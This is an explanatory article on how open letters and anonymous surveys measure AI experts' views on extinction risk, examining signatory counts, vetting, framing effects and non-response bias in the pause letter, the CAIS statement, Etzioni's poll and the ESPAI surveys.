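# Open letters and surveys as measures of expert opinion on AI risk

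## The letters, the surveys and the dispute over what AI experts think

Claims about whether AI experts fear a catastrophe from AI rest mostly on open letters and surveys. An open letter is a public text that people endorse by name, and it can be as short as one sentence. In a survey, researchers ask the same questions of people they chose beforehand, and they usually promise not to publish who gave which answer.

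Writers use open letters and surveys to reach opposite conclusions about what AI experts think. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn" above a list of eminent signatories. Karanam, who helped analyse a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reported that only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. Some headlines about experts refer to very few people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) names two: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, who told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". To interpret claims such as "AI experts fear extinction" or "most AI researchers are not worried", a reader needs to know who was counted, how they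 came to be included, and what text they signed or question they answered.

A small early survey illustrates most of the terms used in this section. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. That figure is the denominator, the number of people who could have answered (or, for a letter, signed), and a count can't be turned into a percentage without it. They invited 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. These groups formed the sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws the people it invites, and whoever picks the frame also decides what "expert" means. In all, 170 people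 answered, a response rate (the share of invited people who answer) of 31%. The rate was 65% for the Oxford conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and 10% for the Greek association.

Non-response bias arises when people who don't answer a survey hold different opinions from those who do. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, telling them it was "biased" and "a waste of time". If many others declined for the same reason, the answers over-represent people who take advanced AI seriously. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the non-respondents by personal email and got three more answers, too few to show whether this had happened. Dreyfus's refusal is also an example of self-selection, in which people decide whether to be counted partly because of their views, as signatories do when they choose to add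 their names to a letter.

The wording or format of a question can also change people's answers, which is called a framing effect. Müller and Bostrom tried to limit this effect by coining a neutral term, "high-level machine intelligence", for machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They thought established words such as "singularity" would make people think of particular camps.

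Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) instead defines it by moral weight, including any harm comparable to extinction or worse. Under either definition, someone can think existential risk is high but extinction is unlikely. A survey question or letter that mentions only extinction will miss part of that person's concern.

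### Three letters, three requests

The earliest of the three main letters is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which appeared when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed two months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its signatories. Both organisers are nonprofits that campaign on extreme risks from AI. The signatory count in the last column is the number of names the organiser has published under the letter.

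| Letter | Date | Organiser | What people signed | Signatory count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | All AI labs should "immediately pause for at least 6 months the training of AI systems" that are "more powerful than GPT-4" | 31,810 |
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ...", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | No published total; roughly 690 names on the October 2024 list |
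| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in" | 134,015 |

These counts change over time. For the Statement on Superintelligence, the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 names in its newsletter soon after the launch. A later version of the statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the Future of Life Institute's current page shows the 134,015 in the table. For the Statement on AI Risk, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The figure of roughly 690 comes from a hand count of the names. About 310 of them are labelled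 "AI Scientists", and these are the necessary starting point for judging what AI researchers think. Nearly all the others are labelled "Other Notable Figures", a group that includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, a former president of Estonia, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes.

The three numbers cannot be read as a measure of growing concern about AI, because the signatories endorsed different propositions. The Statement on AI Risk is about priorities and contains no probability, date or policy, so a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 50%. The other two texts are demands for action. The Center for AI Safety drew much the same contrast in its newsletter, saying that it had meant its own statement to establish a consensus about risk, whereas the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

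Believing that AI could cause human extinction and wanting a pause are separate positions. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Statement on AI Risk while running the kind of company that the pause letter addressed. Someone can think the danger is real but consider a six-month pause useless, unenforceable or helpful to less careful rivals. Someone can want a pause without believing in the extinction risk, since the pause letter also raises propaganda, lost jobs and unaccountable technology companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the answer to readers who still regard human-level AI as hype begins "That's OK", and the institute concedes that its signatories do not all agree with it "a hundred percent".

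The motives behind the superintelligence statement are even more mixed. Its preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction. Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is the institute's launch release, in a copy dated five months after the launch. It collects the reasons of individual signatories, and those of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt are about children and advertising. Supporters also describe the demand itself differently. In the same release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it", while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the best-known signatories, says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A researcher who signed with Russell's understanding of the proposal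 would have reason to object to Tegmark's summary.

Surveys avoid this problem because everyone who is asked a given question responds to the same wording and can disagree with it. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. But survey results apply only to the questions asked, and a dispute from 2016 shows how easily readers can mistake them for answers to other questions.

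### The Etzioni poll

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be disastrous for them. For dates he drew on the surveys of the four groups described above, which pointed to a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Oren Etzioni, in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, an article in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, went after that evidence. Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, complained that the book leaned on Greek data and gave neither response rates nor the phrasing of the questions. (Müller and Bostrom's paper on the survey has both.)

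He then ran a poll of his own, with a more distinguished sampling frame: the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title for people with a long record of significant contributions to the field. In March 2016 the association sent 193 Fellows an anonymous survey on his behalf. It consisted of one question. After quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", it continued: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the same figures for the answers as Etzioni's article:

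| Answer | Share | Fellows (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

In an article whose title was about threat, Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of the respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine within weeks, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe was then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell is the Berkeley computer scientist who would later sign the superintelligence statement. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence will arrive and reported the result as an answer to whether it is dangerous. According to the subtitle of Etzioni's article, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity"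 among the people who should know, but he had not asked the Fellows about threats.

Russell was one of the 54 who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he had been publicly warning about the dangers of AI. Etzioni could get from that answer to the headline only by assuming that anything more than 25 years off is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that anything beyond the horizon is no threat. Dafoe and Russell disputed the second assumption by comparing AI to climate change, which few people would dismiss just because its worst effects are decades away. They also pointed out that 75% of the Fellows had given some date, however distant, so an editor could have used the same data for a headline about experts who think superintelligence is inevitable.

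Their objection is sound. The inference holds for the 20 Fellows who answered "never", because people who think superintelligence will never exist can hardly regard it as a threat, but the poll did not measure whether the other 60 considered it one. The share of respondents who saw no threat from superintelligence could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

The two questions had been separate for decades. Müller and Bostrom recount that in 1973 the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. The scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence and, separately, the risk of a machine "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered the question about risk thought it was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

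Etzioni's answer categories had their own weakness, because "More than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. One Fellow added the comment "Centuries most likely. But not never", and Carmichael (2016), who interviewed Etzioni for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrote that many respondents would have picked "several centuries from now" had the form offered it. This favours Etzioni, since a danger centuries away is easier to set aside than one thirty years away. He was disputing the urgency of the risk. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and the last paragraph of his own article lists the potential risk of superintelligence among valid concerns. The poll is quite good evidence that leading researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon.

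In a short response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and welcomed the agreement that claims about AI risk need data. He did not address the objection to his question.

Dafoe and Russell's data were also limited. They cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom, who did ask about harm, and wrote that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They described it as a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, but only 29 of those 100 had answered, so if the claim is about that group, "more than half" could mean fifteen people. The 15% threshold also combines ordinary bad outcomes with existential ones. In Müller and Bostrom's separate figures, the 29 leading authors gave existential catastrophe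 an average probability of 8%, against 24% among people from the conferences on general intelligence. All respondents were asked to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point. An average of 8% is well above "no threat", but it comes from only 29 people. Etzioni had answers from more eminent researchers, but he had not asked them about harm, so their answers could not support his headline.

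Of the 80 Fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll, 44 gave their names, and he listed some of them to show the calibre of his respondents. Two were Hinton and Peter Norvig, then at Google. Both signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, as did Dafoe and Russell. Hinton and Norvig may have become worried only after the poll, but its results are not evidence of this, because Etzioni did not ask them whether they were worried.

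## What a signature count can show

Before Hinton's name could appear under the Statement on AI Risk, the Center for AI Safety had to reach him, he had to agree with the sentence closely enough to endorse it, he had to be willing to do that in public, and the center had to accept his signature. Every genuine name on an open letter has passed those four steps. A researcher can drop out at any of them, and someone reading the finished list can't tell where. As a formula:

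signatory count = population × share reached × share agreeing × share willing × share published

Each share is a fraction of the people who passed the step before, so the share agreeing covers only those whom the organiser reached.

Here is an invented example. A letter carries 500 names from a field of 20,000 researchers, and two very different fields could have produced it:

| Step | Field A | Field B |
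|---|---|---|
| Reached | half: 10,000 | a tenth: 2,000 |
| Agreeing | 5%: 500 | 50%: 1,000 |
| Willing to sign publicly | all: 500 | half: 500 |
| Published | all: 500 | all: 500 |

A letter could collect the same number of signatures in two fields even if one researcher in twenty agrees with it in the first and one in two agrees in the second. The count is even less informative if the organiser didn't reach a fair cross-section of the field. An organiser who starts with sympathetic contacts will find more agreement among them than exists in the field as a whole.

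The count gives a minimum level of agreement. If all 500 signatures are genuine, at least 500 people, or 2.5% of the field, agreed with the text enough to sign it. The count doesn't show how many others agree. In field B, another 9,500 researchers agree but did not sign.

Who signs an open letter depends a good deal on whom the organiser approached. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the pause letter's early signatories by two MIT students, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally contacted hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures, and got their signatures, weeks before it published the letter. The early names therefore partly reflect whom the institute thought to ask. Calculating the share who agreed to sign would require knowing how many people received that invitation.

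When the population is a company's workforce, its size is easier to find, and dividing by it can reverse the impression given by the raw counts. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed a letter about military uses of AI. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000. Google had about four times as many signers, but they made up about 0.08% of its parent company's workforce, compared with at least 0.4% at OpenAI.

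### False names and vetting

In its first days, the pause letter's list of signatories included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, though neither had signed. LeCun said publicly that he disagreed with the letter's premise. His listing was the worse error for anyone counting expert opinion, because it recorded an opponent as a supporter.

The Future of Life Institute said that before the embargo ended, people had shared the letter on social media and some had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names. It said that it had improved its process and that the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not vouch for the names further down. The institute later adopted rules under which every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if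 it has been in direct contact with the signatory or can link to a public declaration by that person.

This vetting can greatly reduce a signature count. In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec put the pause letter at more than 50,000 signatures, but the institute's published count is now 31,810. If vetting explains the whole difference, the institute published less than two thirds of the signatures it received.

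The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. It also set a minimum standard for whose names it would publish, because the organisers thought this would give the statement more authority. The list is therefore better evidence that eminent people endorsed the statement, but its length is a worse measure of how much support there was, since a lower standard would have produced a longer list from the same submissions. The Future of Life Institute was less selective with the Statement on Superintelligence, whose total at one point included 5,000 names from a campaign group's petition. The difference between the two totals mostly reflects the organisations' different rules for including names.

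An email check establishes that a real person signed, but not that the person knows much about AI or that people who do tend to share the signatory's opinion.

### What people mean by signing

The "share agreeing" in the formula is the share who agreed enough to sign, and people differ widely in how much agreement they need before signing. To study this, Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public addresses, and nearly all the early ones with a connection to MIT, because they expected messages from an MIT account to get through. Their 143 emails yielded 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

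Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about", as one of them put it. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders held that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he expected it to have an impact because prominent people had signed.

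They did all think that companies were developing AI too fast. Their reasons included propaganda, fraud, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. A few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, were worried mainly about existential risk. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that in deciding whether to sign, he weighed up the whole document and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

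Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their study of 37 people has "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", and note that they heard nothing from researchers who had declined to sign. For the narrower question of what a signature means, the bigger problem is that 106 people didn't reply to the email. Signatories with reservations may have been more willing to reply than those who simply agreed, in which case the study exaggerates the dissent. People who found the letter later and signed unprompted may also have agreed with more of it than those the institute had approached. The study is good evidence that someone could sign the pause letter while rejecting its gravest warning, but it gives only a weak indication of how many of the 31,810 signatories did so.

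People can sign a statement without agreeing with all of it, even when it is a single sentence rather than a long letter. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Two days after it came out, he wrote on his blog, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction" (*On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, 2023). He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considers serious risks but no cause for panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

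Schneier's post shows that at least one signature on even the shortest and most explicit of the letters doesn't mean what most readers would assume. He is one of several hundred signatories, and his post doesn't indicate how many others read the sentence as he did.

### Early names and later ones

Signatories of an open letter can often see who has signed before them, whereas people answering an anonymous survey don't see each other's answers. Organisers count on this visibility. According to the Center for AI Safety, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI, and its statement was meant to overcome that obstacle. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take these risks seriously, meaning that each expert knows that others are worried and also knows that the others know it. A young researcher who fears that colleagues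 will laugh has less to fear once Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, have signed the same statement.

If a growing list makes more people willing to sign, the count can rise without anybody becoming more worried. That helps the organiser but makes the count harder to use as a measurement. Not signing also becomes harder once people start to notice who is absent. The Center for AI Safety, for example, remarked in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed".

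The effect is harder to judge when the early names belong to the signatories' employers. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories soon after its release, and by September Fortune (2026) was reporting more than 1,300. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that AI systems that do AI research can be slowed down if necessary. It mentions a real risk of losing the ability to understand or control such systems, but it doesn't mention extinction or call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

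The signatories' published comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), praised the drafting because he thought the text was deliberately ambiguous and went about as far as it could without losing signatories. An organiser can raise the share of people who agree with a statement by weakening it.

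Many of the most senior people in the industry signed. Among them were Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, of the share of each workforce that had signed by the first evening:

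| Company | Share | Signatories | Staff according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The last row is the least reliable. Its source is *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of release. It usually gives these people's employer as just "Google", and at least one of them works in the company's cloud business. The 199 signatories are 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company. The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so these percentages describe the staff of AI companies, and the share among researchers could be quite different. Mowshowitz thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people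 signed.

Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may be more worried, they may have heard about the statement sooner through colleagues, or their chief executive's signature may have influenced them. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the boss, which carried little risk and might even be useful, while one who thought the statement misguided had a reason to keep quiet. Executives' involvement could also discourage people from signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An employee who wanted something stronger, or who suspected a public-relations exercise, might have declined to sign for that reason.

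Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267, or nearly a quarter, preferred to stay anonymous on a list that their own bosses had joined. A wish to please managers can't easily explain those signatures, because anonymous signatories get no credit for signing. If the organisers had required names, as most letters do, the count that day would have been between 867 and 1,134, with no change in anyone's opinion. Any pressure to sign wasn't overwhelming, because about nine in ten people at Anthropic had not signed by the first evening.

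### Private views and public wording

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees on the July list, resigned six weeks later and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". If he is right, these people's public statements understate their fear. Coxon's own signature fits this account, since the July text he signed is about pacing tools and doesn't mention deaths.

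Sceptics suspect that the public statements overstate what people in the industry believe. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that they see the companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and several people with relevant knowledge backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic and previously at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future products, which is unlikely to help sell them, so it is hard to maintain that the fear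 is only a sales pitch. The replies are weaker support for what Coxon said about executives, because they came from people who agreed with him and were willing to say so, and none of them could show what a chief executive says in private. The marketing charge and Coxon's charge against executives could also both be true, but of different people.

Whether staff speak frankly also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 1 October 2026) reported OpenAI's position that an investigation had found the three handling sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.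 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported Korbak's account that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and the letter said that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

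The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and neither account is about signing an open letter. The dismissals came too late to affect the July count, but they could affect the next one. The three researchers said they feared that the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. If their former colleagues believe them, fewer may be willing to sign a critical letter, and the count would then fall even if their opinions stayed the same. There is no reason to expect such a fall if the colleagues believe OpenAI instead.

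### What a list can refute

Despite these problems, a verified list is very good evidence against the claim that no serious expert is worried about extinction from AI. One genuine counterexample is enough to disprove that claim, and the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk provides several. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

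Names also let readers check what a signature means. Hinton has called a 10% risk of extinction a reasonable estimate, so his signature can be counted as worry about extinction, but Schneier's can't, given what he wrote in his blog post. Readers can't check anonymous survey answers this way. But the list can't refute the more modest claim that most experts are not worried, because unworried experts had no reason to sign and the list doesn't show how many of them there are.

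## What an anonymous survey can show

A survey can also count the experts who are not worried, because the organisers choose whom to ask before they know what anyone thinks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the 2023 wave of ESPAI had 2,778 respondents and was, as far as they know, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. After that paper had appeared in a journal, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who leads the project, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, in which she still described the results of the 2024 wave as "coming soon".

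### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

The team began with everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% among the working addresses.

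In this sampling frame, a student with one co-authored paper counts as much as a professor with a hundred. It leaves out people whose employers don't let them publish. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in the *Scientific American* article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that the team had also left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics.

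The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, which made it harder for people to accept or decline because of their views on risk. To test whether payment would help, the team first offered $50 to one twentieth of the list and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment gives people without strong feelings about the future of AI more reason to respond. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and the team sent at least four reminders.

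To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to a random subset of respondents. They also tested for framing effects by randomly assigning respondents different wordings of the same question. Random groups should have about the same opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

Each invitation contained a private link and went to an address that the team had found for a published author, so nobody could take part in someone else's name, as happened when someone signed the pause letter as Xi Jinping. The team anonymised the data they released, as promised, but they could still link people to their answers. They did this to check for bias, when Grace and colleagues looked up the gender, citations and career stage of 369 respondents in public records and compared these with the respondents' opinions. The survey was therefore confidential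 rather than anonymous, which is probably enough protection for a researcher who worries about what an employer or colleagues will think.

### What the respondents answered

One question went to all respondents, who had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then had to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%.

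Near the end, each respondent got one of three further questions, which did not contain that assumption. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit:

| Cause | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
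|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second result is odd because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity. It can't be more probable than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. This is partly because people prefer round numbers. Few would answer 7%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more, and that share differed by only four percentage points between the two questions. The difference could be chance, although the question about control also had the higher median in 2022. Either way, headlines of "10%" and "5%" can describe almost the same set of answers.

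In the 2023 wave, the mean answer for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, well above the median of 5%. Probabilities can't go below zero, so answers can be much further above 5% than below it. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 7, 10, 20 and 40%, the median would be 5% and the mean 9%, with two people accounting for two thirds of the total. If the most worried of them changed 40% to 20%, the mean would drop to 7% and the median would stay the same. Similarly, between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

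Each of these figures is a probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." Grace added the second phrase to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. It covers existential risk in general, and respondents can interpret it differently. One might think of machines that ignore human wishes, another of a comfortable life in which people no longer decide anything important. If someone answers 5%, their probability of literal extinction could be anywhere from zero to 5%. Grace suspects that the extinction part is often small, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and she concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. According to Scientific American, the headlines in January 2024 were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

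### The 85% who did not answer

Suppose that half the respondents give a probability of at least 5%, and picture 200 invited researchers. Thirty of them answer, and 15 of the thirty say 5% or more. If all 170 who didn't answer would have given a lower figure, the share among everyone invited is 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. If all 170 would have said 5% or more, the share is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. For a response rate *r* and a share *p* among the respondents, the bounds are:

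lowest possible share = *r* × *p*

highest possible share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − *r*, the fraction of invited researchers who didn't reply, which is 85 percentage points for ESPAI. Defenders of the survey often mention its size, but having 2,778 respondents only reduces the random error in a percentage, to about two points. Sending more invitations wouldn't bring the bounds closer together unless a larger fraction of people replied. Müller and Bostrom were aware of this in their earlier survey, and told the people they invited that it would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided.

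The survey still gives a useful lower bound. About 1,570 published researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, whatever the others think. That is five times the number of AI scientists on the Center for AI Safety's list, though those on the list are more eminent.

A narrower range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer. AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that they resemble those who did. One is that people rarely left once they had started. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if everyone who left or skipped the later extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

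This argument is convincing for people who opened the survey. Grace also argues that if the questions had put many people off in advance, more of those who opened the survey would have quit when they saw them. That argument is weaker, because the people who most dislike such surveys may never have opened this one, and those who did open it could earn $50 by staying a few more minutes. Anyone curious could also have found out the topic beforehand, because the invitation named the organisers and linked to earlier waves.

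Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer for people with a particular interest in the subject. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning they had discussed it a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had barely thought about the danger are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear. So even if especially worried people were overrepresented, they did not produce the 5% median.

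But excluding worried respondents doesn't make up for the critics who didn't take part. One such critic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to these could support alarming conclusions. He would have preferred "a careful risk analysis" of each danger. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

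Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. That justifies asking the question, but the survey still lacks answers from people who refuse to respond. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is correct for the question that everyone received. It doesn't apply to the three questions in the table, because a respondent who thought that such machines would never exist could enter 0%. The medians for those three questions were no lower.

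Some researchers also suspect that funding influenced the questions, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations in effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk a high priority. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. The team published all the questions, so readers can judge the wording themselves.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so. Two of them gave reasons like Dietterich's, saying they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Grace takes this as a hint that opinion might account for something like 10% of non-response, though she doubts the share is that high.

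Suppose that such refusers would all have put less than 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents, 58% of whom put at least 5% on it. If refusers are 10% of the non-respondents, the share of everyone invited who would put at least 5% on it falls from 58% to 53%. If they are 16%, it falls to 50%, and with any more than that the median drops below 5%. If they are 30%, it falls to 43%. Two out of twelve is 17%, but twelve volunteers are far too few to distinguish between these cases. A fairly modest number of refusals could therefore overturn the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk, but it would take many more to overturn the claim that a large minority do.

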